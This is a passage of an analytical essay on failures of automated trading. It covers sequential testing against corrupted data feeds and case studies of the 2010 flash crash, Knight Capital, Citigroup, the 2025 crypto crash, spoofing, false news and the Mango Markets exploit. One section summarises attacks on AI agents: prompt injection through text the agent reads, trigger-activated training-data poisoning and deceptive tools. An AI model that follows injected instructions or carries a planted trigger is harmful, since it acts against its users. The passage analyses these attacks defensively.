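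Quick trading on poor information can do lasting harm even when nobody is lying. Dugast and Foucault (2018), in *Data abundance and asset price informativeness*, start from the fact that filtering the noise out of data takes time, so rough signals are available before precise ones. When rough signals become cheaper, prices are more likely to reflect them before the precise ones arrive. Precise signals are then less profitable, fewer investors pay for careful analysis, and prices can become less informative.

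In an earlier version by Foucault and Dugast, cheap raw information doesn't reduce the value of processed information if the raw information is very unreliable. This is probably because bad early trades leave errors in the price, and careful investors can profit by correcting them. Very unreliable data may therefore harm research less than data that are usually about right.

### What waiting buys

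If a source is merely noisy, waiting for more data makes a decision more accurate. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to get that accuracy with as little waiting as possible. His sequential test adds up the evidence as it arrives and stops as soon as one answer is far enough ahead, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

Imagine a price that is equally likely to rise or fall. Every millisecond a program receives a reading that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The program waits until one answer is ahead by k readings. The probability that this answer is right is

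$$P=\frac{1.5^k}{1+1.5^k}$$

where 1.5 is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. The table uses the same stakes as before, $2 for a right decision and $3 for a wrong one. In its last column an attacker has tampered with the source so that each reading is right only 40 per cent of the time.

| Lead required | Average wait (ms) | Right, honest source | Profit per decision | Profit per ms | Right, corrupted source |
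|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 60% | $0.00 | 0.0¢ | 40% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 69% | $0.46 | 12.0¢ | 31% |
| 3 | 8.1 | 77% | $0.86 | 10.5¢ | 23% |
| 6 | 25.2 | 92% | $1.60 | 6.3¢ | 8% |
| 10 | 48.3 | 98% | $1.91 | 4.0¢ | 2% |

A program that always took 25 readings and followed the majority would be right 85 per cent of the time. Wald's method is right 92 per cent of the time with about the same average wait, because it stops early when the evidence is clear and uses the time saved on closer cases.

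The fastest program in the table only breaks even. Requiring a lead of two earns the most per millisecond. Requiring a larger lead makes each decision better, but the program then makes too few decisions to earn as much. The best speed depends on how much a mistake costs. If it cost $30 instead of $3, the program would need a lead of at least seven to make any money. All this assumes that the opportunity lasts until the program decides. In a race for a fixed prize it usually doesn't, which is why racing firms act on so little evidence.

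Waiting makes a program more likely to be wrong when its source is corrupted. A program that acts on one reading is wrong 60 per cent of the time, while one that waits until one answer leads by ten readings is wrong 98 per cent of the time, even though it calculates that it is almost certainly right. Scharre gives the real example of VRYAN, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. The KGB judged its agents on whether they brought in information, so the agents sent in bogus reports, and more reports of that kind wouldn't have improved the estimate.

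An independent source does help. If an attacker controls the first source one day in ten and reverses its message, the program can't be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however long it waits. Suppose a second source is also right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the program acts only when the two agree, it acts 82 per cent of the time and is right in almost 99 per cent of those cases. This works only if the errors are unrelated, so two websites that copy the same news agency count as one source.

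A firm's own trading results are another useful check, since an attacker who forges a price feed can't easily forge the firm's profits. To tell whether a program is right 62 or 58 per cent of the time, with a 1 per cent risk of error either way, Wald's test needs about 1,340 trades on average. At a loss of 10 cents per trade, the test costs $134, however fast the program trades. At 100 trades a second, it takes about 13 seconds. If people then take ten minutes to act on the warning, the program loses another $6,000. Most of the damage comes from the slow human response, so a fast program needs an automatic stop as well as an automatic alarm. These figures optimistically assume that the firm learns the result of each trade at once and starts the test when the corruption begins.

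### When the adversary supplies the data

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) applies Boyd's loop to AI agents. For Boyd, getting inside an opponent's loop meant acting faster. An attacker can get inside an AI agent's loop more literally, by writing the web pages and documents that the agent reads. Physical limits gave Boyd's pilots some protection, since fooling a radar took stealth or jamming, but anyone can write a false statement.

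Each of the four steps is open to attack:

- **Observe.** In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.
- **Orient.** An attacker can plant false or malicious material in a model's training data months before anyone uses the model. The material may have no effect until a particular phrase triggers it.
- **Decide.** Tampering with a model's later training can make it favour malicious sources.
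- **Act.** A software tool may do something other than what its description promises, so an agent that means to query a database may hand the whole database to the attacker.

Schneier and Raghavan write that the speed of the loop is "irrelevant when the adversary controls your sensors and actuators". The break-even formula suggests that speed can be worse than irrelevant, because once an attacker has pushed accuracy below the break-even point, every extra decision adds to the expected loss. Schneier and Raghavan come closer to this when they add that speed can itself be a vulnerability, because it leaves less time for verification.

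One summary of the problem is "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent can't verify its inputs, a smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, and a fast and secure one must have limited abilities. This is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. Wald's test shows that a system can gain a little accuracy by taking a little more time. An agent could make small trades immediately but wait for a second source before making large ones.

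Schneier and Raghavan's argument about checking is harder to rebut. They say that AI can't verify its own integrity because the check would rely on the same corrupted mechanisms. A reader commented on the essay that people often build reliable systems from less reliable parts, and gave hospitals and shops as examples. That is true when the parts fail independently. But two copies of one language model are likely to follow the same hidden instruction, so the second copy adds little reliability.

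If a model's training is corrupted, rather than its news feed, waiting for more news won't help, and even an independent news source may not, because the model can misread that too. The check has to be something that doesn't rely on the model's reading of the data, such as a person, a model with different training or a fixed limit on order size. A fixed limit works within microseconds but can't tell a false report from a true one, which a person may be able to do if given minutes.

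## Official investigations of accidental failures

Official investigators have reconstructed several accidental failures in financial markets, starting with the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

### The US share market, 6 May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US shares, jointly investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Their staff released the full findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the main passages in *The Flash Crash*.

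Prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program's target each minute was 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

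Because its sales were tied to volume, the program sold faster when volume surged, even though the price was dropping. Such a rule sounds prudent because a busy market can usually absorb more. Over the three previous days, traders had exchanged about 5,900 contracts a minute on average. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,600 a minute.

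Part of that volume came from high-frequency trading firms. They bought contracts at first, then began selling them, competing with the mutual fund's program for the same buyers. Often the buyer was another high-frequency firm that soon sold as well, a pattern that became known as the "hot potato" effect. This trading raised volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the program could not distinguish it from other volume.

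Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to buyers who keep them. Those 100 contracts count towards the market's volume, so the program sells 9 more in the next minute. If traders instead pass each contract on ten times, the same sale creates 1,100 contracts of volume and the program sells another 99. The loop gain rises from 0.09 to 0.99, even though the program does not use the price. The figure of ten is invented, but the example shows how other programs can make a seemingly cautious rule dangerous.

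The selling also spread to shares, as some traders bought the cheap futures while selling shares, or funds that track the S&P 500, to profit from the price difference. By 2:45:28, the futures order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange built it to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a stated level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard pauses trading if such a chain would move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent at the time. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the reopening price. The price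 steadied and soon began to rise, although the program had sold less than half of its contracts before the pause.

Many shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Many of these came from ordinary people's orders, including stop orders. By 3:08, the futures price had nearly returned to its level before the drop, and most shares were trading normally again.

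Exchanges later cancelled the trades that were at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price. This limited the damage, but the cut-off treated similar trades very differently. For a share trading at $40.00 at 2:40, an investor whose stop order sold it at $15.90 got the share back, while one whose order sold it at $16.10 lost $23.90 if the price returned to $40.00. The risk of cancellation also gives people less reason to buy during a crash, when their buying would help to end it.

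The total losses are hard to calculate because whatever a panicked seller lost went to the buyer, unless an exchange cancelled the trade. The investigators also left the trigger open to dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market data company, argues that the mutual fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately. In response, they cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders. But Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation, that the usual link between the futures and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down.

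### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues are the main source on this question. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official investigators relied partly on an early draft of their paper. Agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" uses a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. From more than 15,000 accounts, it identifies those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts. It calls the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. It classifies both groups by their trading on the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour on 6 May couldn't affect its label.

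| | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts, average for 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading, 3–5 May | 34% | 10% |
| Share of trading, 6 May | 29% | 9% |
| Largest net holding | about 4,000 contracts | about 1,500 contracts |
| Trading pattern while prices fell | no significant change overall | significant change |

The holdings are good evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the crash. While the price was falling, investors who were building or cutting large positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000. Most of the excess went to other traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling shares.

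For the last row of the table, Kirilenko and colleagues statistically related the change in each group's holdings in each second to the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. High Frequency Traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and they did much the same during the crash. Market Makers normally bought when the price dropped, but that pattern changed during the crash.

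Even so, the high-frequency firms' normal trading could make a fall worse. On the three days before the crash, High Frequency Traders made about 34 per cent of the sales that hit the best standing bid, but 55 per cent of the last 100 before that bid dropped. They were especially likely to take the last bids at a price, and they behaved similarly on 6 May, when far fewer bids were left.

Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell significantly further. That was few compared with the mutual fund's 35,000, but nearly twice as many as all the bids left in the order book at 2:45:28. Because each sale now moved the price further, the loop gain could rise even if these traders responded to a falling price exactly as before. The rise in the branching ratio that Filimonov and Sornette measured during the crash fits this explanation.

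The evidence favours the view that high-frequency trading amplified the crash but didn't start it, though even the amplification is partly an inference. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from their comparison, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their test found no significant change among high-frequency traders, but it used about 13 minutes of data and could have missed one, although it did detect a change among the Market Makers.

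A more serious gap is that their data included only completed trades. Cancelling an offer to buy isn't a trade, so the comparison can't show whether high-frequency firms cancelled theirs during the fall, or how much difference it made if they did.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's failure is much easier to explain because it began inside a single firm. Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges.

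The fault went back nine years, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold so it would stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

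In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. This would have been safe if the new code had replaced the old code on all eight of Knight's servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The exchange's program started on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the completed trades. Another part of Knight's software detected that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router.

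Knight's attempted repair made the problem worse. Its staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code, which began to send the same endless stream of orders.

It took about 45 minutes for Knight to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 every second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 companies' shares, and sold $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions:

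$$\frac{\$460\text{ million}}{45\text{ minutes}} \approx \$10.2\text{ million per minute}$$

Knight's loss averaged about $170,000 per second, or $2.2 million per customer order. The final amount also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the unwanted shares.

Knight's trading affected the prices other investors got, making some worse and others better than they otherwise would have been. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent. In 37 of those, it did more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent.

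Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Beginning at 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. If they built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second. Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff noticed the growing position on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limit, sent no automatic warnings and lagged behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the orders continued. A simple automatic limit would probably have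 prevented most of the firm's loss, even if no one understood Power Peg.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to set its prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC's technical account is detailed enough to be convincing, but it gives only a combined figure for the $460 million loss, so it's less clear how much came from the missed server and how much from the failed repair.

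### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

Unlike Knight's failure, the US Treasury market's sudden jump two years later had no identifiable cause, even after five public bodies investigated it for months. They published their findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (July 2015).

At 8:30 that morning, a report on retail sales was slightly worse than expected. Investors bought government bonds, which raised their prices and therefore lowered their yields, a normal reaction to such news. *Joint Staff Report*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues from the five bodies, describes how the price of the 10-year bond then rose sharply from 9:33 to 9:39 and came back down, all within 12 minutes and with no apparent news.

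A shortage of liquidity probably amplified the round trip. In its summary, the U.S. Department of the Treasury notes that liquidity deteriorated during the event, on a day when trading volume reached a record. Heavy trading was also an unreliable sign of liquidity in 2010.

Prices reversed within minutes. The yield on the 10-year bond moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day but closed only 0.06 points below where it opened, according to the law firm Proskauer. Those who bought near the peak lost money to those who sold to them, so no single loss is comparable to Knight's.

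The investigators identified several conditions that probably contributed, but Proskauer quotes their conclusion that the analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause". There may have been no single cause, as theories of interaction would lead us to expect, or the investigators may have missed it. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the episode gives only modest support to those theories.

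Comparing it with 2010 is also difficult. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that they classified accounts by trading behaviour, while the Treasury investigators classified them by the type of organisation that owned them. The same firm could therefore count as a high-frequency trader in one study but not in the other.

### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a group of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered an order worth $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

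Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of a trader's $444 billion sell order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares on European markets before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes.

The controls blocked 57 per cent of the erroneous order and let through the remaining $189 billion, which was still more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The slowness of the selling algorithm did far more to contain the mistake. Less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion was sold, because the algorithm spread its sales over hours and the trader had time to cancel the rest. Its designers presumably chose this pace to get better prices, but it also served as a safeguard.

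The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it a further £33.9 million, partly for breaking the PRA's rule that firms must have effective controls on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024). The two fines total about £61.6 million.

These cases were about Citigroup's conduct. To show that the bank should have blocked a $444 billion order, regulators didn't have to determine how much of the fall in prices came from Citigroup's own sales and how much from other firms' traders and programs reacting to them, so the cases left that unresolved.

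### Cryptocurrencies, 10 and 11 October 2025

The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 began with real news. The technology writer White recounts in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that President Donald Trump escalated the trade dispute with China at 4:50 pm Eastern time on 10 October by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff. Ordinary markets had closed, but cryptocurrencies trade around the clock.

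Many cryptocurrency traders had borrowed heavily to make bigger bets. Such traders have to leave collateral with the exchange, and if it no longer covers their losses, the exchange's software automatically closes their positions, which is called liquidation. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which can push prices down and trigger more liquidations. Software can complete each round of this loss spiral in a fraction of a second.

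Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions, the most in the history of cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling* (Weiss, 2025). The data company CoinGecko reports that $3.21 billion of this was liquidated in a single minute, 25 minutes after Trump's post. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, which is usually much larger than the traders' losses. If a trader puts up $1,000 to make a $10,000 bet and the bet is liquidated, it counts as a $10,000 liquidation, but the trader loses about $1,000.

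The market recovered part of the fall over the weekend, and by Monday bitcoin was trading at about $115,000. It is unclear why the selling stopped, but forced sales tend to run out once exchanges have closed the weakest positions.

The main dispute is over Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and a token called USDe. Ethena, the company behind USDe, designed it to stay close to one dollar. Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reports that USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance during the crash. Traders who had used USDe as collateral suddenly appeared to have much less collateral.

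The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* criticizes Binance for valuing collateral such as USDe at the prices on its own exchange, when other exchanges had more liquidity and so more reliable prices. Suppose a trader has 1,000 USDe as collateral and needs at least $800 to keep a position open. If Binance values the tokens at 65 cents each, they count for only $650 and Binance closes the position. At a price near one dollar, the position would stay open.

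Relying on an exchange's own prices creates a second feedback loop. If forced sales on Binance include the collateral, they lower its price there, which leads Binance to liquidate more traders. Averaging prices from several exchanges would weaken this loop because sales on one exchange would have less effect on the average.

Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the investment firm Dragonfly, blamed Binance for liquidating positions that it shouldn't have. He said its systems were so unstable that market makers couldn't move their holdings. Normally, a market maker could buy USDe cheaply on Binance and sell it for more elsewhere, bringing the two prices together. Ethena's founder, Guy Young, argued in The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* that the problem was the price on Binance and not the token, because Ethena had continued to redeem USDe throughout, including $2 billion in 24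 hours.

Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, also blamed Binance, but for its marketing campaigns. The Defiant concluded that no single party was responsible, and cited the tariff threat and excessive borrowing as well as the price feed.

These people know the market well, but several of them had money or a reputation at stake. A precise timeline would help more than further opinions. If USDe fell on Binance only after most of the liquidations had happened, the price feed could have ruined some traders but couldn't have caused the wider crash. If USDe fell first, the evidence that the feed caused the crash would be much stronger, but investigators would still need to know how many of the liquidated traders had used USDe or similar tokens as collateral.

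### Sorting the cases

| Case | Type | What started it | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 2010 | Interaction | A large sale tied to trading volume | Rapid trading among high-frequency firms and disappearing bids |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Single-system fault | Old code on one server | No automatic stop, and a failed repair |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | Probably an interaction | Unknown | Falling liquidity |
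| Citigroup, 2022 | Single-system fault | A trader's input error | Controls that blocked only part of the order |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Interaction, possibly with a fault at one exchange | News of a tariff | Forced sales and perhaps a poor price feed |

The 2010 crash is the hardest to classify. The mutual fund's program did what its users had asked, and a test of the program on its own would have shown it selling 9 per cent of trading volume. A similar test of Knight's eighth server would have revealed the fault almost immediately. One could still call the fund's program faulty, since a program that sells $4.1 billion of futures should probably take price into account.

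This difference affects how far we can trust the explanations. An engineer can rerun Knight's old code with and without the missing counter and see whether the endless orders return. But testing what would have happened on 6 May 2010 without the mutual fund's program is impossible, because it would require every other firm's software and the decisions of thousands of people.

The type of investigation may also affect how a failure is classified. The SEC and the British regulators were deciding whether particular firms had broken rules, so they looked for faults inside those firms. The investigators of the 2010 and 2014 events had to explain why a whole market moved, so they looked at how traders affected one another. Knight's orders must have set off reactions from other programs too, but those reactions had little bearing on whether Knight had adequate controls.

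We also can't learn from such reports how often a similar fault does no harm. Other large sales tied to volume may have passed without trouble, and if a bank blocks a mistaken order completely, there is no crash to investigate. The SEC described Knight's 2011 error of $7.5 million in its findings on a loss about 60 times as large. Many smaller errors probably never appear in a public document, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these five cases.

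Investigators who conclude that a failure was accidental may have missed an attack. More than four years after the official findings on the 2010 crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working in Britain, with spoofing the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash.

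## Documented attacks that misled trading systems

Attackers have misled trading systems with false orders, news and prices. In another case, two brothers set a trap for trading bots whose main advantage was speed. Court cases over such attacks produce evidence that market data can't supply, such as source code, messages and testimony about a trader's intent.

### False orders

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. In April 2015 US authorities accused him of spoofing that market for about five years, using trading software that a programmer had modified for him.

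Spoofing works because the order book gives clues about what the price will do next. When there are more contracts on offer than traders are bidding for, the price is more likely to fall. A program can measure this with the order imbalance,

$$I=\frac{B-S}{B+S}$$

where B is the number of contracts in bids near the current price and S is the number on offer. Suppose both are 3,000, so the imbalance is zero. A spoofer adds offers to sell 1,000 contracts, a little above the best price so that nobody buys them straight away. The imbalance drops to −0.14. Programs that now expect a fall sell or lower their bids, and the price moves down by one step, which is worth $12.50 per E-mini contract.

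The spoofer buys 200 contracts at the lower price and cancels the 1,000 false offers. The book looks balanced again, the price moves back up a step, and the spoofer sells the 200 contracts at a $2,500 profit. The spoofer can then do the same in the other direction with false bids.

False offers cost nothing unless someone accepts them, so the main risk to a spoofer is a large buyer who takes every offer up to the spoofer's price. Sarao's software reduced this risk by keeping his offers several price levels above the best offer and moving them whenever the market moved.

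Checking the data for errors would not have exposed him. The order book was accurate, because any buyer who reached the price of one of his offers could have traded with it. But the offers gave the false impression that he wanted to sell. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so a single cancellation is poor evidence of a trick.

### Sarao's part in the 2010 crash

The prosecution's case against Navinder Sarao rests on his share of the order book. According to the criminal complaint, his software kept $170 million to $200 million of sell offers in the book for about two hours on 6 May 2010. These made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell offers, and the software changed them more than 19,000 times. If genuine buy and sell orders were balanced, his offers would have made supply look 25 to 41 per cent larger than demand. He made about $879,000 that day. The CFTC argued that he contributed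 to an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash.

This is plausible. Market makers who see heavy supply for two hours may bid for less, and the order book was already thin when the mutual fund's program began selling at 2:32 pm.

The timing fits poorly with the claim that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, because he switched off the layered offers at about 2:40 and the steepest part of the fall came in the next five minutes. His offers were also much smaller than the mutual fund's sales. At the price the fund was getting, they amounted to between 3,100 and 3,700 contracts that he didn't intend to sell, while the fund's program actually sold about 35,000 before the five-second pause and 75,000 in all. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) doubted that one trader's spoofing caused the crash and thought that market conditions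 and a large, badly executed sale could have been enough. Sarao also used similar tactics on many other days when the market didn't crash.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the loop gain seems to have been unusually high on 6 May, and a tactic that did little on an ordinary day could have done much more. But everyone else's selling that afternoon could also have had a larger effect than usual. Sarao probably contributed to the crash, but that doesn't distinguish him from hundreds of honest sellers. The crash would probably have happened without him.

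Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million. No court had to decide whether his orders moved the market, because spoofing is a crime in the United States either way. The offence is placing an order intending to cancel it. In January 2020, after he had helped the authorities with other investigations, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

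### False news

On 25 August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old in California, forged a press release from Emulex, a maker of data-storage equipment. He had sold borrowed Emulex shares, hoping the price would fall, but it had risen. The release announced that the chief executive had resigned, the SEC was investigating and the company would restate a profit as a loss. Jakob had worked for Internet Wire, a distributor of press releases, and knew how to make the forgery look routine. Internet Wire sent it out, and Bloomberg and other news services repeated it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts Emulex's loss at $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

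The $2.2 billion is the fall in the total value of Emulex's shares, most of which were not sold. Shareholders who kept their shares had recovered most of their money by the end of the day, while those who sold before the company's denial took the real losses.

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the hijacked Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. Share prices dropped within moments and recovered once the agency's staff and the White House said the report was false.

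The false headline of 7 April 2025 appears to have been an error, and no one has shown that it was an attack. Shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. Posts on X then claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. CNBC displayed the claim on air without confirming it, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4 per cent that morning, was briefly up more than 3 per cent, then fell back when the White House denied the report.

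| | Emulex, 2000 | Associated Press, 2013 | Tariff pause, 2025 (an error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price move | Emulex shares lost more than half their value | US share indices fell about 1 per cent | US share indices rose several per cent |
| How long the false report moved prices | 16 minutes, then Nasdaq halted trading until the company could respond | A few minutes | Well under an hour |
| Who gained | Jakob, about $241,000 | Whoever bought near the low; no sign that the hackers traded | Whoever sold near the peak |
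| Legal outcome | Jakob pleaded guilty and received 44 months in prison | US charges in 2016 against two Syrians, then believed to be in Syria | No known charges |

Two days after the false headline, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5 per cent. Anyone who bought on the false report and held until then would have made money. A program that tested headlines for plausibility would probably have accepted the false headline, since it described something the president was about to do.

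### How much of this needs automation?

The Emulex hoax is the best reason to doubt that automation matters much in these attacks. People still made most trading decisions in 2000, yet the forged press release caused a far deeper fall than the Associated Press hoax did in 2013. People can overreact to false news without software, as London traders did in 1814 when they celebrated a false report of Napoleon's death. Language models don't seem to be harder to mislead than those people were, since the three that Wang and Saxena tested also sold when given the Emulex text.

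The comparison is slightly unfair to automated trading, though. An accounting fraud would have destroyed much of Emulex's value, so a fall by half would have been reasonable if the release had been true. Explosions at the White House would have had a much less certain effect on the value of 500 large companies. The trading in Emulex also involved some automation, since some investors had probably left stop orders with their brokers.

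Automation seems to change the pace of these episodes. The whole Associated Press episode, including the recovery, took less time than the fall in Emulex shares. A false report that survives for only a few minutes can still do as much harm as a longer-lived one, because the harm depends on how many shares change hands in that time. Traders selling 10,000 shares a minute for 16 minutes would sell 160,000 at the wrong price, while programs selling 60,000 a minute would sell 180,000 in three minutes.

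Automation also lets a false report affect programs that don't read the news. One program might sell because a report contains the words "explosions" and "White House", and a second might then sell because the price fell. Trading records don't show how much of the selling on 23 April 2013 was of each kind, so the popular account that news-reading algorithms caused the drop is partly a guess.

In each of the three cases, people also missed a chance to stop the false report. Internet Wire didn't call Emulex before sending the release, the hackers got into the Associated Press through a phishing e-mail, and CNBC put up the headline before anyone had confirmed it. Traders who saw the claim from both CNBC and Reuters may have thought that two newsrooms had checked it, but neither had.

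### False prices

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform whose software made loans without an employee's approval. A user deposited collateral, the software looked up the collateral's market price, and the user could borrow other cryptocurrencies worth up to a share of that value.

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the Mango Markets platform's own token. He then borrowed about $110 million against perpetuals (futures with no expiry date) whose value depended on that price, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

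Although one account loses whatever the other gains, trading with oneself was profitable here because the software lent against the gain and the trader could abandon the loss. In an example with invented numbers, a trader opens two accounts, and the first sells the second a contract on 100 million tokens at 4 cents each. The trader then spends a few million dollars buying the token on exchanges where it rarely trades, until the price reaches 54 cents. The second account now shows a gain of $50 million, and the software lends $40 million against it. The first account has lost $50 million but holds only a small deposit, so the trader abandons it. When the price drops back, the collateral is worth almost nothing and the $40 million is gone.

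A bank clerk would probably have questioned why an obscure token had become more than ten times as valuable in less than an hour. The software could have included a crude safeguard against such jumps by using an average price. If the token trades at 4 cents for all but the last half-hour of a day and at 54 cents for that half-hour, the day's average is about 5 cents. The second account's gain would then have been about $1 million instead of $50 million, less than the trader spent on raising the price. But a slow average also lags a real collapse, so the platform would sometimes lend too much against collateral that had just lost its value. Binance's critics made a related complaint about the crash of October 2025, when the exchange valued collateral at its own unusual prices.

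Eisenberg later returned $67 million under a settlement with the organisation of token holders that governed Mango Markets, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. That would leave about $43 million of the $110 million unreturned. The other users who had deposited the cryptocurrencies he borrowed bore the losses.

The legal argument was about whether anyone can defraud a program. Eisenberg called his trades a successful and legal strategy, but in April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) quotes Jonathan Schmalfeld, a lawyer who had doubts about the verdict: "He didn't even lie to the machine." The price of MNGO really was high when the software read it.

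Judge Arun Subramanian largely agreed on the wire fraud charge. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he acquitted Eisenberg of that charge and threw out the other two convictions, leaving prosecutors free to retry them. One of his grounds was that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. On wire fraud, he reasoned that Eisenberg hadn't misrepresented the value of the collateral, because the platform had calculated it itself. He also reasoned that the platform had no terms of service and that nothing showed that pressing a button marked "borrow" included a promise to repay.

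Prosecutors appealed, filing their brief on 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also see nothing special about the algorithm, since banks use software to approve loans too, and people could pause Mango Markets and did so after the attack. This last point seems technically right to me, but it also helps the defense, because the money had already left by then. The appeal appears to be undecided.

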